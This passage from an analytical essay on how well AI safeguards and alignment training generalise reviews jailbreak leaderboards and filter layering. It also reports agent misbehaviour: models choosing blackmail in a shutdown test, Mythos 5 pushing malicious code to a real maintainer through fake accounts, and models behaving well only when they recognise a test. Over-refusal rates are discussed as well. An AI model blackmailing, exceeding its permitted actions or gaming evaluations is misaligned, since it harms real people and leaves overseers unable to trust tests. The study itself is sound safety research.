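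A list of forbidden content also affects what counts as a break. In June 2026, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers from Fable 5 on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the restriction on cyberattacks as broken. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

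Both positions could be partly right. Anthropic's list allows high-level descriptions of cyberattacks, so an alarming answer may still be within the rules. But a developer that both writes the rules and judges whether a jailbreak has broken them has an obvious interest in defining a break strictly. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. Disputes like this one would be easier to settle if outsiders applied such a scale.

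### How deployed systems differ

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared several companies' safeguards in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. The researchers started with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. They combined these into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by an experienced tester, then ran the attacks in stages against 360 harmful requests. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

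| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

All four companies face the same public jailbreaks, and two have built systems that resist a wide range of combinations. This is evidence against the claim that safeguards must fail outside a short list of attacks. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the results, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, who has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade, was fairly pessimistic about effective defenses against misuse until recently but has changed his mind.

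The result is consistent with the later breaks because Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the model, including the automated one that had beaten constitutional classifiers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls the test a floor and warns that passing it does not certify a model as secure.

The automated scoring may also have missed some universal jailbreaks. It missed 23.6% of the answers that human judges counted as successful. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked every time would score only about 76%, barely above the threshold. In biology, where the scoring missed 33%, even a perfect attack could score below the threshold. The missed answers are unlikely to explain the gap between the two pairs of models, since the same scoring found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for one pair and none for the other.

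Protection also varied by subject within a single company. Ten of the designed attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

In its announcement, FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defenses. The test cannot confirm this, because an outsider sees only whether an answer came back, not which layer stopped it. The companies' publications do show that they arrange their layers differently. Anthropic surrounds its classifiers for Fable 5 with access controls, the model's own safety training and monitoring after the fact. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first filter checks for a dangerous topic and, if it finds one, triggers a more compute-intensive classifier, whereas their own first stage checks for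 jailbreak attempts.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described defense in depth across the stages of research, use by employees and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that outside parties test the protections against misuse. OpenAI blocks some outputs and monitors most uses of its models. It tightened these measures after an incident in July showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

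A second layer adds more protection when it fails on different inputs from the first. Suppose, for illustration, that two filters each miss 4% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, 0.16% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 4% still do. Cunningham and colleagues found that the judgments of two separate classifiers were more alike than those of their probe and a separate classifier. They also found that combining the probe with a classifier gave the lowest attack success rate. They measured this on recorded jailbreaks, whereas an adaptive attacker would search for inputs that both layers miss.

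### Narrow in attack form or in forbidden outcome

The image results are a warning about defenses built against specific forms of attack, such as perturbations within an Lp ball or a list of jailbreaks, because an attacker loses nothing by trying a different form. Changing the subject doesn't help an attacker in the same way, since someone who wants a chemical weapon gains nothing by asking about fraud, even if the filter ignores fraud completely.

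Step 3 of the argument should therefore not count a safeguard as narrow just because it covers few subjects. But constitutional classifiers learned their rules from a limited set of examples, and the attackers who beat them asked about the same subjects but disguised their requests differently. For these filters, the argument's conclusion still applies to the form of an attack. Blocking 95% of synthetic jailbreaks, or even withstanding half a million attempts in a bounty program, did not show that the filters would stop a new method of attack.

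The tests also don't show how much of the filters' strength comes from defining them by content. Anthropic trained them on large amounts of varied data, used capable language models as judges and rebuilt the system after each round of attacks. A defense trained on known jailbreaks might also have done better with that much data and effort.

When a safeguard covers a narrow set of subjects, its gaps are at least visible in advance. Anyone can read Anthropic's list for Fable 5 and see that its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover ordinary fraud. The developers can then add a category, generate new examples and retrain, or leave the subject to another safeguard. But nobody could have listed in advance the disguises that would get past the two-stage version. Experts found them only by searching for them.

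## Training against particular kinds of agent misbehavior

A filter for weapons content deals with people who want something harmful, but an AI agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. Developers usually train against this after a test has exposed a particular kind of misbehavior, and hope that the training also covers kinds they haven't seen. Because there may be no attacker, this problem is closer than most jailbreak research to the question of robustness to natural shifts in photographs.

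### The blackmail test

In a well-known test, a model handles email at a fictional company and has a goal such as serving American interests. The emails reveal that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and that he is about to wipe the model, with the approval of the company's leaders. The model can accept the decision, object openly or threaten to expose the affair. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several developers sometimes chose blackmail in tests like this.

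Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had done so. They mostly blame a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think a model in a situation that its safety training doesn't cover falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about hostile AIs. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. That fits their account, because the safety training had shaped a character called Claude. Their diagnosis resembles mismatched generalization, which Wei and colleagues proposed as an explanation for jailbreaks.

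### Training on near copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests. To reduce this, they had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI didn't take the unethical option lowered the rate only to 15%.

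Next, the researchers kept the same kind of scenario but changed the answers. They gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote its training answers, for example to respect established rules and be open about its uncertainty, then deleted the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of answers, but in the new set it spent more time on the ethical reasons for its choice. Training on these answers cut the rate to about 3%.

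They also tried a quite different kind of data, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The AI gives its opinion but takes no action.

| Data added in training | Millions of tokens | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behavior | 30 | 15% |
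| Scenarios like the test, with good behavior and reasons | about 30 | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, with reasons | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

Training on the advice did as well on these tests as training on 28 times as much data that resembled them. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score in a separate automated audit, which covers a broader range of misbehavior. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in that audit.

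This is the clearest case in language models of what the argument from image models predicts. A developer who looked only at the three tests would have seen the rate fall from 22% to 1%, without being able to tell whether the improvement was broad or narrow. Kutasov and colleagues call training on near copies risky because it can leave the problem in place while making the test unable to detect it. The audit also limits what we can credit to the reasons in the answers, since the 85-million-token set included reasons too, and they helped on the tests but apparently not in the audit.

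Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had any training on these test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test sensible for a narrow problem, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. They object to it for blackmail because they see that as a symptom of a broader fault.

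Kutasov and colleagues describe the advice data as far outside the test's distribution, which is debatable. The two differ greatly in form, since the data consists of chats about somebody else's problem and the test involves an agent with tools, but both raise the same moral question of whether a good goal justifies breaking rules or escaping oversight. So the test results show that training on advice can carry over to actions on that one question. The audit is better evidence that it carries over to other questions.

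### Documents and stories about good behavior

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text that contained no sample conversations. Some of it was documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why, and is separate from the lists of blocked content behind its filters. The rest was fiction about AIs that behave well, which did not target blackmail. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was probably so high because the experiments began with a model that had not yet had Claude's usual safety training.

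In another experiment, on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for its better attempts. But the models had not fully adopted the character described in the documents. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, as does Opus 4.5.

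The documents are meant to shape what a model learns from its later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with documents about a model spec, a written description of how a model should behave. They added these documents after the model's general training and before it saw any examples of good behavior. In their toy example, they fine-tuned two models on the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie de Meaux. One model's documents had explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's by pro-American values. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*, the first model then preferred accessible products in art and fashion, while the second took pro-American positions on policy.

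This matters for step 2 of the argument because the two models generalized differently from the same narrow set of cases. More than one value could explain those cases, and the documents determined which one each model learned. An ImageNet network learning to recognize ducks has no such guidance on whether the bird or the water matters. Language models may therefore generalize better from narrow training than image networks did, if their earlier training points them toward the right explanation. Li, Wichers and colleagues report that their method also substantially reduced misbehavior by agents.

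OpenAI had less success with a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, another on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one, and the third on neither. All three then learned to reason through problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, without any safety training.

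On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best and the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did worst, as expected. On tests of agents, which included tests for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding problems, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. In chat, documents about badly behaved AIs mostly helped as much as documents about well-behaved ones. OpenAI suggests that either kind may simply make the subject of AI misbehavior more prominent to the model.

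The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's documents described AIs in general, whereas Anthropic's described Claude's own principles at length. Anthropic also followed its documents with safety training, which OpenAI deliberately left out. And OpenAI's documents did help on a version of the blackmail test, where those about good AIs worked better than those about bad AIs. Still, OpenAI's comparison with bad AIs is a useful control, because Kutasov and colleagues compared their story-trained model with one not trained on the stories. Some of their improvement could therefore come from the stories' subject rather than the good example they set.

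### Fixes for one failure that carried over

Training against a single failure can improve a model's behavior beyond the tests used to develop the training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent worked on one failure and tried to improve results on several public benchmarks for it without making the model less capable. The strongest methods also reduced misbehavior on a benchmark that the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. These methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had trained.

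Using several benchmarks may be part of the reason. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three for privacy violations, and a method that exploits a quirk of one would probably do badly on the other two. Kutasov and colleagues' near copies all shared the structure of a single kind of test, which made it easier for a model to learn that structure and little else.

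These results come from the best methods the agents found, so they show that a targeted fix can carry over, but not how often. They also mainly concern transfer from one measure of a failure to another measure of the same failure. Whether training against deception would also prevent blackmail is a harder question, and closer to the one Kutasov and colleagues' audit addressed.

### An agent that knew the attack was harmful

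An incident in July 2026 was less encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, its safeguards against cyberattacks were off, and it took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

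Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode for the institute without internet access. When a model's history on a long task becomes too long to process, the system replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue, with a simulator producing the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the attack.

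After about four such additions, Mythos 5, when asked, said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked when it continued the task, and did so in every run even with 16 additions. An explicit prohibition, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, although the facts behind the prohibition had not stopped it.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear mismatch between answers and behavior in three models, all from Anthropic.

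Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. That would be a serious limit on the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had used those methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, so it probably used them on Mythos 5 too. If so, a model trained to give good advice could give good advice about this attack but would still carry it out.

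Lack of breadth in the training is one possible cause. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect training that rewards task completion, and the model's arguments are consistent with this. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning but acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

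If rewards for finishing tasks cause the misbehavior, the closer parallel is the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described, and adding more varied safety examples might not be enough. Kutasov and colleagues likewise do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages cheating.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside its models, were cautious about alignment training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which shows that some training carries over but a lot of apparently sensible training does not. Lindsey describes what usually happens at a company that has tried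 many such methods, so the statement deserves more weight than one favorable experiment.

### Variety in text and in photographs

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near copies. This looks like the strongest parallel with the image research, where more varied photographs helped image networks under several natural shifts but more photographs of the same kind did not.

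In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of variety fairly directly. They took training exercises in which a user makes a harmful request, kept the user's message unchanged, and added descriptions of tools that were never needed and longer, more varied background instructions. Models trained on a mix that included these exercises improved slightly but significantly faster on the tests of agents. The additions resemble the random edits in AugMix, which alter a photograph without changing its correct label.

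*Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates the comparison with a network that learns to recognize forks. A developer can broaden the training set by varying features that don't matter, such as the pattern on the handle, or by adding cases near the edge of the category, such as forks with two or six tines. For an AI system, the edge cases would be decisions like whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control. The essay describes the analogy as loose and finds that little research has tested the idea directly on alignment.

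The resemblance is probably partly a coincidence. The largest effect in *Teaching Claude Why* came from the quality of the answers, not from variety. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. When the researchers skipped that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%, even though the dilemmas covered the same range of situations. A label such as "panda" can't be improved in this way because it is either right or wrong. The closest thing to an explanation in the image research was a caption, and captions added almost nothing to CLIP's robustness.

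The advice data also differs from the near copies in several ways, including its format, its subject matter and who faces the dilemma, and nobody has shown that it is more varied. The extra data may also serve a different purpose. More varied data gives an ImageNet network examples of things it has rarely seen, such as sketches, whereas a large language model has already been trained on many descriptions of honesty and blackmail. Safety training has to teach it which of these to act on, and a clear explanation may do that better than a wide range of cases.

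### Models that recognize tests

All of these results depend on tests, and a language model, unlike an image classifier, can sometimes detect that it is being tested. An image classifier applies the same calculation to a photograph in ImageNetV2 as to a user's photograph, and nothing in its training encourages it to classify more carefully during a test. A written dilemma, however, often contains clues that it is a test, such as an affair that comes to light just when the model could use it. A model's training data may also describe the test, which is why Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose general training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario.

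A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognizes a test in a share r of runs and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves with probability m in the others. The measured rate is then

(1 − r) · m

If m stays at 20% while r rises from 0 to 95%, the measured rate drops from 20% to 1%, and the model behaves no better in real use than before. (These figures are invented.)

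Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. The researchers cannot say how much of this improvement is real, because Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point.

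The same doubt arose over Sonnet 4.5, one of the two models that Anthropic had trained on near copies of the blackmail test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same work, attributes this to the model realizing when it was being tested. To check, Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to make it less inclined to treat a situation as a test. Unlike a comparison of older and newer models, this check compares the same model on the same cases with and without that recognition. Training on near copies may have made Sonnet 4.5 better at spotting tests, though neither source establishes this.

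Reading a model's written reasoning catches only some of these cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model's belief that it was being tested did not appear in what it wrote. The problem may be growing, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

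Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may treat an attack as harmless. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 32% of the institute's exercises, but in 89% of all runs its reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated. It might have behaved differently on the real internet. However, Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated during the original incident, and the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

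A test for agents can differ from the training data in subject, format and length but, like the training data, still look like a test. This may also be true of the audit in *Teaching Claude Why*. The blackmail scenario could not have appeared in Sonnet 4's general training data, but the model could still have detected that a situation was contrived, and training on advice about ethical dilemmas might have made it quicker to do so.

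## How to test a narrow defense and what to claim for it

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that jailbreak researchers should work on simpler problems, with results that others can measure and reproduce, and that not every paper has to address the whole problem. This is nearly the opposite of making tests broader and more realistic, which is the natural reaction to so many failures outside the test set.

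### The case for simpler targets

Researchers have used adaptive attacks to break more than 50 published defenses, most of them for image models. Schwinn and colleagues blame these failures on a focus on benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation, and they fear that research on language models will repeat them. They also expect fewer corrections this time, because language models are expensive to run and automated attacks on them are inefficient, so few researchers have the means or the incentive to check someone else's defense. Nasr and colleagues checked 12 defenses later in 2025, but they used a lot of computing power.

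A typical jailbreak test can easily mismeasure a defense. Updating the language model that judges the answers can drastically change the results. The test requests may also mix unrelated concerns. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A poor total score may then reflect a developer's choice of rules rather than a weak defense.

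Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing one narrowly defined harm at a time, such as obeying an instruction to use slurs, because detecting a slur is much easier than judging whether an answer is harmful. They also suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Testers then know that a successful prompt exists, so an attack program that can't find one is too weak. With an ordinary chatbot, a failed attack can mean either a strong defense or a weak attack. Image researchers could run a similar check by removing the limit on how much an attack may change the picture, because an attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed.

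### When the target replaces the goal

This is good advice for comparing attack programs, but riskier for showing that a product is safe. A developer could do well on the secret-key test with a filter that blocks the exact key, and an attacker could still get the key by asking for it backwards. Even a perfect score would be little evidence of how the model handles questions about nerve agents.

Schwinn and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They warn that simplified settings can create a false sense of security, as with image defenses that did well against Lp attacks but failed under simple color changes or different weather. They also point out that people, not automated attacks, discovered the past-tense weakness, and that a real attacker faces a system of filters and monitoring instead of a single model.

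The proposal presents simpler targets as a complement to broader assessments, so these objections don't defeat it. But Lp robustness was also a simple, measurable and reproducible target, better defined than any that jailbreak researchers have, and it still predicted accuracy on new photographs poorly. A narrow target is safest when it is the thing people want, such as a model that never gives out a particular recipe. When it stands in for a broader goal, the developer also has to measure how far success on it carries over to that goal.

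### Effective robustness for refusals

The measure that Taori and colleagues used for photographs adapts easily to refusals. Let d be the share of direct harmful requests that a model refuses and w the share of reworded ones. Then

effective robustness = w − β(d)

where β(d) is the share of reworded requests that comparable models without the defense refuse when they refuse a share d of the direct ones. The figures in this example are invented.

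| Model | Direct requests refused | Reworded requests refused | Reworded requests refused by comparable models | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| B | 90% | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

A developer who tested only direct requests would choose A. But A does hardly better on reworded requests than any model that refuses 95% of direct ones, so its defense added almost no protection against rewording. B's defense does seem to carry over to new wordings. With only 100 reworded requests per model, the standard error would be about 5 points, so chance could easily explain A's advantage but not B's.

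The developer would also need to know B's relative robustness before crediting B's advantage to the defense. If B already refused 68% of reworded requests before the defense was added, the defense contributed only two points, and the rest of B's advantage came from something else in its training.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, publishes a simpler measure, the Resilience Gap, which is a model's safety score under normal conditions minus its score under jailbreak attempts. All 39 models that MLCommons tested scored lower under jailbreak attempts. A's gap is 35 points and B's is 20, so B also does better on this measure. But a model that complied with every request would have a gap of zero, the best possible result. Its effective robustness would also be about zero, but on that measure a zero correctly earns the model no credit.

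Estimating β is the hard part. Taori and colleagues had 78 standard image models whose accuracies varied widely. Current chatbots refuse nearly all direct requests, so they cluster at one end of the line, and outsiders rarely know which defenses a supposedly comparable model already has. For now, this measure is most practical for small open models with published training data.

### Harmless requests

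A model can also score higher on effective robustness by refusing at random. In another invented example, a comparable model refuses 90% of direct harmful requests, 50% of reworded ones and 3% of harmless ones. It is then changed to refuse a random 40% of the requests it would otherwise have answered.

| Requests | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful | 90% | 94% |
| Reworded harmful | 50% | 70% |
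| Harmless | 3% | 42% |

Comparable models that refuse 94% of direct requests would refuse about 56% of reworded ones, so the altered model has an effective robustness of 14 points. It has learned nothing about harm, but only the last row shows this. B's 20 points are therefore hard to interpret without B's refusal rate on harmless requests, and a fair comparison also requires A's rate.

The harmless requests should be easy to mistake for harmful ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes 450 prompts that pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar unsafe ones. The lab lists the test as saturated, so it no longer separates the best models well.

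A harder test is BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity group SecureBio. It consists of 542 biology prompts written by experts with doctorates and sorted by risk. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports separate scores for refusing hazardous prompts and for answering benign and borderline ones. On October 29, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign and borderline prompts. A week later it answered 56.7%, while its refusal rate on hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. Testing only the hazardous prompts would have missed this large improvement for biologists.

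These figures also show that the refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless requests are counted. An average over all traffic, like the 0.05% for constitutional classifiers, doesn't show how often people whose work is close to the forbidden subject are refused, so a developer should report both rates.

Scores also change after release. In SecureBio's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of hazardous prompts to refusing 74%, apparently because Google had added or tightened a filter outside the model. xAI's Grok 4.7 went from refusing 88.5% to about 80% within a month. A result without a date may therefore describe a system that has since changed.

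Some testers combine the two kinds of error in a single score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a Safety Index built from five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals survive common jailbreak techniques. The index averages a model's refusal rate on harmful requests with its compliance rate on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, giving more weight to refusals. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment. This is close to what Schwinn and colleagues recommended, and Artificial Analysis is open about what the index omits.

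A single score makes it easier to choose between products but hides the trade-off between refusals and answering harmless requests. Suppose refusals counted for two-thirds of a weighted average. A model with 99% on refusals and 60% on harmless requests would score 86, and so would a model with 86% on both. A hospital laboratory and a homework app would need different weights, so both rates should appear next to the total.

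### Withholding whole families of attack

A developer who randomly splits known jailbreaks into training and test sets will probably overrate the defense, because versions of the same trick end up in both sets. A better approach is to withhold a whole family of jailbreaks from training. For example, the developer can train the defense on role-play, persuasive appeals and optimized strings, test it on ciphers, and then repeat the process, leaving out each of the other families in turn.

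Testers first have to decide what counts as a family of attacks. MLCommons (2026) sorts jailbreaks by mechanism. This is more useful here than sorting them by subject, because two prompts about different weapons may rely on the same trick. MLCommons plans to implement attacks from every branch of its taxonomy in code that others can audit and rerun, and to revise the taxonomy as new strategies appear.

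The worst result matters at least as much as the average, because an attacker can choose the attack family that works best. An average attack success rate of 10% over five withheld families could mean 10% for each, or 50% for one and zero for the other four.

Developers will normally want to release a version trained on every attack family. The results on withheld families then apply to the training method rather than the released model. They are a reasonable guide to how that model will handle a new family if the new family is no stranger than the withheld ones, but nobody can guarantee that. Withheld families are a static test, so the developer also needs adaptive attackers.

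The developer should withhold a separate set of cases to test ordinary variation. For a chatbot, these could be questions real users asked after training ended, or harmful requests in tenses and languages missing from the safety data. For an agent, they could be the harmful goals from the chat data, rewritten as tasks that use tools. The developer should report the scores on familiar and new cases side by side.

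These tests don't work once their cases leak into training data, as Addepalli and colleagues suspected had happened with the 100 public requests in their study. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on 78 model releases, keeps its benchmark items private for this reason. But outsiders can't rerun a private test, which conflicts with the reproducible research that Schwinn and colleagues want. A sensible compromise is to publish the attack code and scoring method, keep the current requests private, and release them when a new set replaces them.

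### One attempt and many

In its test of chemical weapons safeguards, Gray Swan reports that a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.943²⁰ ≈ 69% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1 − 0.986²⁰ ≈ 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

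Real attempts may not be independent, because some attackers and techniques are much better than others. In an invented example, a tenth of attackers know a technique that works 48% of the time, while everyone else succeeds 1% of the time. The average is still 5.7% per attempt. After 20 attempts each, practically all the skilled attackers have succeeded at least once, but only 18% of the others have. That makes 26% overall, compared with 69% if every attempt were independent with a 5.7% chance of success. Yet even 69% is a large underestimate for the skilled attackers, who are the ones the developer has most reason to worry about.

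Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 suggests that differences like this are large. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts broke a model. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, anyone who made a few hundred would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Factors other than skill may also have contributed, since many participants may have given up after a few messages, and break rates ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across models.

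The true figure can also be higher than 69% if attackers learn from each refusal, or lower if the developer closes accounts after repeated suspicious requests. So it would be better to measure success after one, 20 and several hundred attempts by the same attacker than to calculate it from a single rate.

### The cost and severity of a break

Reporting the cost of a break helps readers judge which attackers a safeguard will stop. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, or about 18 for Gemini 4 Neon and 71 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Multiplying that number by the price of an attempt gives a rough cost, but this estimate leaves out skilled labor, new accounts and the work of checking whether an answer is correct. FAR.AI measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak more directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts that cost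 below $300 for two of four leading models.

If testers find no break, they should report how hard they tried. After n independent attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a thousand failures, for example, the rate could still be 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 95% chance of getting through.

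Breaks also differ in how much harm they allow. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, proposed a severity scale in November 2026. The scale resembles CVSS, the software industry's system for rating security flaws, and grades a jailbreak on the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

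The draft scale that Anthropic published earlier for cybersecurity shows how such a rating can work. It runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get its level, which they can then raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is level 0, however easy it is to find or use.

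That rule makes a jailbreak's severity depend on the date. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate 0.

People can also dispute it, because the rating depends on which existing tools they compare the model with. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that AI companies often contest the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report and set the timetable for fixes themselves. A common scale wouldn't end these disputes, but a company would at least have to explain which criterion it scores lower and why.

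### Wording a claim

"Robust to jailbreaks" is a bad claim because readers can't tell what would refute it. The developer should instead state what the defense protects, which attackers it is meant to stop, how and when it was tested, and what it doesn't cover. The developer should also separate the subjects they deliberately left out from the attacks nobody has tried, since only the deliberate omissions are a known limit.

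For one of the adversarially trained image networks in the comparison by Taori and colleagues, a fair claim would be:

> This ResNet-50 was trained against changes of up to 8/255 to each color value. It averages 47% accuracy under four Lp attacks, compared with 21% for a standard ResNet-50. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 48%, compared with 76% for the standard model. On the new photographs in ImageNetV2, its accuracy is 1.35 points higher than its accuracy on unaltered images predicts. These results do not cover attackers who can make larger or different changes.

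For a filter on a chatbot, with invented figures:

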